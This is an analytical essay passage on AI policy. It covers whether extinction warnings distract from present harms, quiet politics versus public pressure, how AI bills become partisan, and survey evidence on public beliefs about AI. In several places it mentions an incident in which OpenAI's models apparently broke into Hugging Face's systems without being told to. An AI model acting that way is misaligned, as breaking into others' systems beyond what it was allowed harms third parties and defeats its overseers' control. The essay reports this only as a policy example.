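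Luccioni and LaCroix suggest that alarm about AI can support strict licensing, which protects large companies, and that it also helps companies escape ordinary legal duties. Different companies may well want different things, or one company may want different things from different bills. But if supporting a rule and opposing it both count as evidence of the same strategy, no lobbying record could count against the theory. To test the theory, one has to specify in advance which rules a company would support, such as those with high fixed costs, and which it would oppose, such as those that make it liable for damage.

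### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is easier to test. It was already common in 2023, when an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered online experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines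 in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values here are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

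| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
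| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the topic of extinction distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Most of them rose slightly, and only the impact rating in the second experiment fell. That fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale is worth taking seriously because, relative to the scale, it is not much smaller than the effect on fear of extinction. But it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The effect there and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction but not with one as large as the second experiment suggested.

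The experiments have limits. Participants read a few headlines once, in 2024, and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, because they could rate them all highly. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

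Nobody seems to have replicated the experiments since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still cites this one paper as the evidence that individuals aren't distracted. It calls the wider question contested because the experiments couldn't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

There is some indirect evidence on this wider question, and it doesn't support the distraction claim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the famous open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with press stories about chatbots and suicide. The researchers want to mobilize the public through everyday harms, so the finding suits them, but it suggests that a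 present harm did more than warnings of extinction to interest people in regulation.

Luccioni and LaCroix also supply evidence against their own claim. They describe halts to data center construction, lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, a record copyright settlement by Anthropic, and a European rule requiring companies to mark AI-generated content, all of which happened while warnings of extinction were widespread. There might have been even more action without the warnings. Someone could test this by comparing hearings, research grants and enforcement cases before and after September 2026, when the warnings suddenly became much more prominent.

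Some people oppose AI without endorsing the industry's picture of an all-powerful machine. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses the extinction warnings as self-promotion and complains that they mask everyday harms such as copyright theft.

### What AI can do now

One charge against the companies is that they exaggerate what their products can do. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the promised productivity gains are unproven, citing a METR study in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. The participants were experienced open-source programmers using tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2025) worried at the time that people would misread the result as showing that AI tools weren't useful in general.

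Newer results suggest a speedup instead. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the original study were now about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup, because some programmers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

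In a survey published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). That estimate is very doubtful, because programmers in the first study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. Still, the 2025 slowdown is no longer reasonable evidence of what current tools do.

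Losing this premise weakens only part of the argument. Luccioni and LaCroix use the slowdown to question claims about productivity, and they already grant that some coding assistants may save time. Whether extinction talk distracts people doesn't depend on how fast anyone writes code. Companies also still have an incentive to impress investors, although a company that describes its product's power accurately is not exaggerating.

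A more serious problem for them is that they describe the dangerous machine as fictional. Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. But the models in the Hugging Face incident, the subject of Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), were real. They were far from superintelligent, and philosophers may disagree about whether they had goals in any deep sense, but it matters more to a regulator that they broke into someone else's systems.

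Luccioni and LaCroix make a good point when they say that talk of "rogue" agents in the same incident made a security failure at OpenAI look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. If anything, the point gets stronger as models become more capable, since a company that tests a more dangerous system has more reason to contain it. They would apply existing law on negligence and consumer protection, which would let a court hold a company responsible without deciding whether its software has a mind. This could work well for damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack but would work badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a case.

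## Whether safety law needs public pressure or needs to stay out of party conflict

People who want laws against catastrophic risk disagree about how far to involve the public. Some think legislators will defy the AI industry only when voters are paying attention, so they want to make voters care first. Others think the parties start fighting over an issue once voters care about it, and that a safety law is most likely to pass while neither party is identified with the subject. Both groups want roughly the same laws, so they mostly disagree about politics rather than the odds of a catastrophe.

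### Quiet politics

Suppose a safety rule would cost one AI company $50 million a year and be worth $1 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit would be almost seven times the cost. But the company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while almost nobody would write to a senator over $1 a year.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on company takeovers, a subject that matters greatly to managers but interests few other people. Organized managers got to write the rules, which Culpepper attributes to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. His main finding, stated in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

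Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, and that they can pay attention to only a few issues at once. Officials settle many of the other issues with help from expert committees, whose members often come from the industry concerned. AI fits this description rather well, since the rules are technical and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

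The industry also has plenty of money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed to have raised $140 million by spring 2026. Safety campaigners would struggle to match that, so they have good reason to seek votes instead.

Some evidence suggests that voters can beat organized business. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's top spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But the Chamber takes up causes its members agree on, and voters often care about those already. The study is therefore weaker evidence about obscure technical rules, where Culpepper expects business to win.

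Business can also win on issues that get public attention. Swiss voters defied business associations in referendums on immigration and executive pay. But when the associations united against an inheritance tax, they said it would kill small firms, the press repeated the claim, and public opinion turned against the tax.

Readers can also mistake a striking poll result for evidence of public attention to AI. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a September Politico survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 62% said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. This doesn't support Wilkins's conclusion that an anti-AI presidential candidate would crush a pro-AI one, because the question was about an imaginary job and not about whether respondents would change their vote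 over AI.

### Waiting for a window

Public attention often arrives suddenly, after something goes wrong. The political scientist John Kingdon built an influential theory around this in 1984. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarize it as three streams of activity:

- **Problems:** the troubles that compete for officials' attention.
- **Policies:** the solutions that people have ready.
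- **Politics:** who holds office, what interest groups want, and how officials read the national mood.

When the streams come together, a policy window opens, and someone with a bill ready has a chance to get it passed. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem.

Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test. In *After Disaster*, he compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that harm could come to one, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will change anything.

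The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event usually isn't enough, and opportunities to change policy tend to arise as experience of a problem accumulates. Even then, many new laws only give existing programs more money.

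This creates a problem for people who worry about catastrophe. An oil spill can lead to a law to prevent the next one, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody to pass a law, so campaigners need near misses. Birkland's definition includes near misses, and arguably the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, but not a gradual rise in what models can do. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 didn't meet the definition, because it came on slowly and experts had expected something like it, though it greatly affected what Congress and the press discussed.

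A corporate scandal can also create an opportunity to pass regulation. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026) is an interview with Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who have surveyed nearly 70,000 people on the subject. One of their cases is Dodd-Frank, the American financial reform of 2010, which Senate Republicans were blocking. Senator Carl Levin's staff went through about two million emails from the bank Goldman Sachs and found employees crudely disparaging investments that the bank was selling to its clients. Levin confronted the bank's executives with the emails at a hearing, and the Republican opposition collapsed within days. Culpepper says the Republicans disliked the bill as much as ever but didn't want to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

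Their other American success is a privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, was collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke over the misuse of Facebook data. Legislators hurried to pass their own law in 2018 because they could amend it later, and technology companies soon tried to weaken it. Mactaggart proposed a new ballot measure in 2020 that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and it passed with about 56% of the vote.

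These cases show that public anger can beat a well-funded industry, but not how often it does. Lee concedes that the average effect across all scandals might be small. Mactaggart was also rich and unusually stubborn, and most causes don't have a backer like him.

Several AI campaigners have concluded that they need public support. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to recruit people worried about their children or a nearby data center. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to town halls, unions and churches, and building a coalition around a shared fear of concentrated power.

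### When angry voters get the details wrong

A large movement will include many people with mistaken ideas about AI. Culpepper's answer to this worry, in an interview with Kempf (2026), *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, is that public anger forces politicians to act and people who have worked on the problem for years supply the details. On this view, voters can be wrong about how a technology works and still be right that nobody is supervising it properly, just as a driver who doesn't know what inflates an airbag can be right that the carmaker should have tested it.

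I would expect this to hold only when the mistake doesn't affect the remedy.

People can support outside testing of frontier models even if they think a chatbot recites stored answers. But if they think AI is dangerous only inside a robot body, they may want a law about robots, and a politician who wants credit for responding to that concern may well write one.

Culpepper accepts that governments will regulate too much when the public is angry and then roll back the rules that turn out badly, but prefers this to letting the side with the most money decide what good policy is. Kempf objected that governments often pile new rules on top of bad ones instead of repealing them. Industry lobbyists also have a large say in which rules to roll back once the public looks away, and they have no particular reason to start with the useless ones. The 2018 loosening of Dodd-Frank may be an example. The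 change applied to a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which fell into crisis in 2023.

### The case for having no party owner

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a mass movement would damage the cause. Movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, but useful AI safety policy changes with the technology. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Members of an AI safety movement also couldn't tell whether they were winning, because they couldn't observe a fall in extinction risk the way road safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht expects causes with clearer goals, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement, and would prefer narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as artists or young people.

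Leicht's best example partly supports the case for public pressure. Ninety-nine senators voted in 2025 to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption. Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. But Leicht thinks this pressure worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

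Other advocates worry more about party conflict. *Preventing AI safety politicization* advises against letting any group become the symbolic "owner" of AI safety. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* draws a similar lesson from climate policy and warns that opponents will try to break up bipartisan support.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) give the most detailed evidence on how AI becomes a party issue. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also wrote four case studies of the votes, hearings and speeches behind five laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

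The survey found a fair amount of agreement between the parties. Some 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference by party. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. They also disagreed when a use of AI involved an existing partisan dispute. For police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while for self-driving cars the figures were 28% and 31%.

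The response rate was about 2%, and legislators already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample was also small, at about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if it were random, the six-point gap on social and ethical risks would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +22 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed, but better evidence that they disagreed about policing, where the interval for the gap is about 16 to 50 points.

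### Four triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can set off party conflict:

| Trigger | What tended to win support from both parties | What tended to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Privacy, transparency, a new technical problem | Racial bias, on which the parties already disagreed |
| Policy tool | Telling people about the use of AI and asking their consent | Heavier duties, such as reporting applicants' race |
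| Stakeholders | Academics; established industries that AI threatened | Business groups on one side, civil rights groups on the other |
| Policy area | Government's own use of AI | Areas with settled party positions, such as insurance regulation |

Political scientists use "policy subsystem" for the officials, interest groups and habits of thought that form around a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. AI could belong to almost any of these subsystems. In subsystem shopping, a bill's sponsors steer it toward the subsystem where it will meet the least resistance by choosing how to describe the problem, which policy tool to use and which witnesses to bring. The better-known practice of venue shopping means choosing a friendly institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

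A good example is Idaho's HB 118, a 2019 bill on pretrial risk assessment, the use of software to help decide whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. As first written, the bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that such programs could let in racial bias. One representative denied that the bias existed. A spokesman for Idaho's criminal defense lawyers replied that the existing bail system was the real injustice, and that the bill would obstruct reform. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, had become involved in an old argument about race and criminal justice.

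Chaney and his allies then changed the subject to secrecy. They argued that outsiders could not know how much weight a program gave to each factor. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," Chaney said. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill now looked like one about government computers in general. After it narrowly cleared the committee, legislators removed the bias requirement but still required the software's documents to be open to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

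The bill also had a powerful supporter in Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers. These insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill, and he testified for it.

This success is an awkward model for safety campaigners. To get a unanimous vote, the sponsors gave up the clause that would have required testing the software for fairness. An organized industry also got a law it wanted, much as Culpepper would expect on a quiet issue. Safety campaigners could copy Chaney's talk of black boxes, but would have more trouble finding an ally like the bail insurers. Publishers might pay to fight AI companies over copyright, but it is hard to think of an industry that would profit from tests for biological weapons risk.

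Two Colorado bills divided the parties to different degrees. In 2021, the state passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. At the hearings, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favor, ten insurance associations were among the opponents, and no academics appeared. The vote followed party lines. A year later, the state paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. A pause is a fairly strong measure, so a bill doesn't have to be mild to win votes from both parties. But the bills differed in subject, witnesses and opponents, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

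Agreement on a mild rule may not last, either. In 2019 both parties in Illinois backed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small bloc of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw the law as a first step, while Republicans saw it as a mild rule that might head off stronger ones.

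All five bills in the study became law, so it can't show that bills with support from both parties pass more often. Colorado's insurance bill passed without Republican support because Democrats controlled the legislature. That route is much harder in Congress, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The cases also predate ChatGPT, and none concerned catastrophic risk. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation has since narrowed, partly because AI developers have become better at lobbying.

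### What each view predicts

Culpepper's work conflicts less with this study than the campaigners' quarrel suggests. Culpepper and Lee told Grossmann that scandals have little effect when voters already take their opinion from their party, or when the news splits along party lines. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning outlets stressed weak regulation and right-leaning ones stressed the founder's bad character, so the public never united to demand new rules.

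The dispute therefore turns on whether AI can become important to voters before it becomes a party issue. Advocates of pressure think it can, and that waiting leaves the field to industry. Their critics think publicity will bring party conflict with it. The two views lead to different expectations about an issue that campaigners have mobilized:

| What to check | If lack of pressure is the main obstacle | If party conflict is the main danger |
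|---|---|---|
| Bills that few voters notice | Industry blocks them or empties them of content | Modest ones pass with votes from both parties |
| Bills after attention rises | More pass, despite industry opposition | More stall, except where one party has control |
| How legislators vote | Members of both parties desert the industry | Votes follow party lines more closely |
| The text of the law | Duties on developers get stronger | Useful clauses drop out, or other causes crowd them out |
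| After attention fades | Industry lobbyists weaken the law | The law's fate depends on which party wins |

If a little-noticed bill passed with votes from both parties and put real duties on frontier developers against their wishes, it would seriously weaken the case that safety law needs public pressure. The fear of publicity would seem exaggerated if a loud campaign won the same duties with the same broad support. A party-line law in a state that one party controls would be little evidence for either view. The push in Congress in September 2026 is a promising test because attention to AI rose so quickly.

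A better measure of a campaign's success than the number of new laws is whether a law makes a frontier developer do something about catastrophic risk that it wasn't doing before. Legislators can answer a loud campaign with a symbolic law and a quiet one with a rule so mild that companies already follow it.

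## How far public beliefs about AI are mistaken

Each of these views assumes something about what voters believe, such as that they overrate the danger or mistake a commercial product for a powerful mind. Surveys can test some of these assumptions. However, nearly all the surveys cover only the United States, and some of the most quoted results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Is AI already sentient?

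The best evidence on changes over time comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, has run since 2021. In 2023, about one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Someone could support those rights without believing that any existing system is sentient.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the next wave, from late 2024. In a sample of 1,099 adults that matched the census, 17% said sentient AI existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. The margin of error on the 17% is about 2.3 points either way, so the small drop since 2023 may be chance, but there is no sign that belief in AI sentience rose.

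Far more people want to ban the development of sentient AI. An earlier summary of the survey put support for a ban at 69% in 2023, while Pauketat and colleagues give 62% for the same year and 66% for 2024. Support therefore either fell or rose slightly, depending on which 2023 figure is right.

AIMS doesn't show whether the public disagrees with specialists, but *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. It reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table gives each group's median answers, meaning that half the group gave a lower figure and half a higher one.

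| Chance that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The public and AI researchers have surprisingly similar views on whether AI can have experiences. The public is a little more willing to believe that AI has experiences today, but also more willing to believe that it never will. This similarity doesn't show that the public is right, since AI researchers are experts on building the systems and not on consciousness. But it counts against the idea that talking machines have fooled ordinary people while the people who build them know better.

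In a study of 300 US residents by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds granted ChatGPT some possibility of conscious experience. People who used such tools more often were more likely to do so, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. That headline overstates the result, because thinking something is possible is different from thinking it is true. Peters (2026) makes the same mistake in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, which cites the study as evidence that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

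### How the same opinions can produce 5%, 20% and 67%

These figures look contradictory, but one set of opinions could produce all of them. Imagine 100 people. Thirty-three are sure that no AI is conscious, 47 put the chance at 5%, and 20 put it at 60%. Their answers would depend on the question:

| Question | Result for the 100 people | Closest real result |
|---|---|---|
| Is any AI conscious now, yes or no? | 20% say yes | About one in five (AIMS, 2023) |
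| Is there at least some possibility? | 67% say yes | About two thirds (Colombatto and Fleming) |
| How likely is it? (median) | 5% | 5% (Dreksler and colleagues) |
| How likely is it? (average) | 14% | 16% (Dreksler and colleagues) |

The example shows that a campaigner could accurately quote any of these numbers, though real opinions are more complicated than in the example, and the surveys used different terms and sampled different people. The yes/no question doesn't record anyone's doubts, and the question about possibility counts a person with a 5% suspicion the same as a firm believer.

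Scales that start at "not at all" have another problem, because some people will attribute a trace of consciousness to almost anything. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes a study in which most participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to GPT-3, an early language model, and to a robot vacuum cleaner. Very few of them probably thought that vacuum cleaners deserve legal protection. A survey meant to inform a law has to ask about something more meaningful than a trace of consciousness, such as whether the system can suffer.

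Many surveys blur this distinction. Peters points out that a being might be conscious without being sentient, and gives the example of someone who sees a white wall and finds the experience neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Other researchers use "sentience" more broadly. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants read about an imaginary AI, and the description of its sentience covered sensory perception and information processing as well as feelings and moods. Because a chatbot processes information, someone who understands the word that way could call it sentient without being mistaken about the machine.

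Survey results also depend on where researchers find participants. Many recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Pauketat and colleagues put the 2024 AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to their representative sample, and the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Only 11% of the Prolific users thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17% of the representative sample, and 57% wanted to ban its development, compared with 66%. The Prolific users were more educated and more liberal, and 64% of them had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But adjusting for such differences explained little of the gap in attitudes, so researchers can't make a Prolific sample represent the country just by reweighting it.

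This comparison also complicates the finding that heavier users attribute more consciousness to chatbots, because the Prolific users knew AI better and were less likely to think it sentient. Perhaps familiarity makes most people more skeptical while the few who talk to a chatbot every day grow attached to it, but neither study can show that. People who already suspect that chatbots have minds may also choose to talk to them more.

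### Do people believe what they tell a survey?

Peters lists ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", from pretense to delusion. Some respondents may give the answer they think the survey expects, and others may be signaling that they belong to a group, such as an online fan community for a companion chatbot. People can also imagine that a chatbot is a friend because it makes the conversation more fun, much as they care about a cartoon character, and still deny that it is conscious when asked seriously. Others may decide to act as if a chatbot were conscious, just in case, without thinking that it is.

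Everyday language about AI is even weaker evidence of mistaken beliefs. In *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation reports that people it interviewed in the United States and India talked about what chatbots "know" or "think" because they lacked other words for it. People also say that a computer is "thinking" when it freezes.

One way to test whether a belief is genuine is to see if it affects what people do. Peters worries that people who believe a chatbot is conscious will trust it too much. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this link in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, treating experiences such as emotions separately from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. According to Comșa, they found that people who attributed consciousness to a model were, if anything, less willing to follow its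 advice. So the belief may be genuine for some people, but it doesn't seem to make them trust chatbots too much.

Only a minority of people believe that some AI is already sentient, often tentatively. Most experts also lean against the idea but can't refute it. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks agnosticism is the only justified position. By that standard, the 38% of AIMS respondents who said they weren't sure gave a reasonable answer, while people who are certain that ChatGPT has feelings, or that no AI ever could, go beyond the evidence.

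### How people think a chatbot works

The mechanics of a chatbot are not controversial in this way, so a survey can mark the answers right or wrong.

Most Americans evidently don't think first of science-fiction robots when they are asked about AI. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. A first association doesn't reveal what people fear, but the result gives little support to the view that fear of AI comes from films about killer robots. About half of those surveyed had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022.

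Knowing what a chatbot is doesn't mean knowing how it works. The survey behind the database misconception was a poll of 2,301 adults in August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. Mishra analyzed the full data and found that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Many fewer knew what happens when someone asks one a question:

- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.
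- 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned.
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

The word "guessing" may have put off some respondents who had roughly the right idea. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer, which closely resembles consulting a database. But neither point explains why a fifth of the public believe that chatbots answer from prewritten scripts.

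People also misunderstood how these systems learn. Only 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The belief that chatbots follow rules written by programmers may matter most for safety policy. A chatbot's behavior emerges from training. Developers can train a model to behave differently and test whether it does, but they can't delete a line of code to stop it from helping with weapons. Someone who believes in written rules will probably think AI is much easier to control than it is, and may see little need for outside testing.

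### Do people know that AI makes things up?

Developers say a model "hallucinates" when it invents something and presents it as fact. In the Searchlight poll, 51% picked the right meaning, while 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

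That conclusion doesn't follow, because the question tested knowledge of jargon. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that asked about both the term "hallucinating" and whether AI makes mistakes. It surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, two months after the Searchlight poll. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74% agreed that it can be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. Just 9% believed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

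These results also weaken Mishra's hunch that the database misconception stops people from noticing errors. About 45% of the public held that misconception, but only 9% in the Wisconsin survey denied that AI may get a fact wrong. Another 25% neither agreed nor disagreed, so the misconception might still leave some people unsure. Most of the others seem to have learned that AI is unreliable without knowing why, perhaps because 53% had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real.

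This is roughly what Culpepper's argument depends on. Voters can understand a problem fairly well even if they understand its mechanism poorly, at least when they encounter the problem in everyday use. They don't encounter loss of control over a frontier model that way, so the reassuring result on hallucination may not apply to it.

### Does the public overestimate the danger?

Polls in September 2026 produced startling headlines, such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A single figure can hide large differences between answers, as Anadolu Agency's *Anket* shows in its breakdown of Politico's poll. Asked about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% called it seriously high, and about a third called it moderate. People in the last group may well think that humanity will probably survive. The Express Tribune's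 *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried the agency's English report, which said that about two thirds warned of "moderate risk". That is true only if the two thirds includes everyone who gave the two stronger answers.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers don't show how likely respondents think that is, since a parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance of a child's death without overestimating that chance.

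The closest thing to an expert benchmark is the survey Alexander cited, in which more than half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. There is no agreed standard for whether a 10% chance of extinction is "moderate" or "seriously high", but many reasonable people would call it seriously high. By that standard, the 37% of the public who gave one of the two strongest answers don't look more alarmed than the researchers. The view of the 17% who call extinction almost certain is harder to defend, as is equal confidence that there is no danger, because both go well beyond anything experts agree on.

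In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well. A good forecasting record might help people decide which experts to believe, but these results so far give little reason to prefer either group's judgment on the longer-term risks.

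The public's fears are also less exotic than headlines suggest. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Respondents had to choose one, though many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But if a false picture of a scheming robot were driving public concern, one would expect more respondents to choose AI agents than human malice.

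Public support for drastic measures depends on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that developers should suspend work on it to reduce the risks. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A politician who quotes only the Politico figure will probably overstate public support for a halt.

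### Underestimating what AI can do

Some mistaken beliefs make AI seem less capable or easier to control than it is. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. The statement is wrong as a description of how these systems behave. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, though this happened nine months after the survey and may have changed some people's minds. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot has no will of its own, which is a reasonable opinion.

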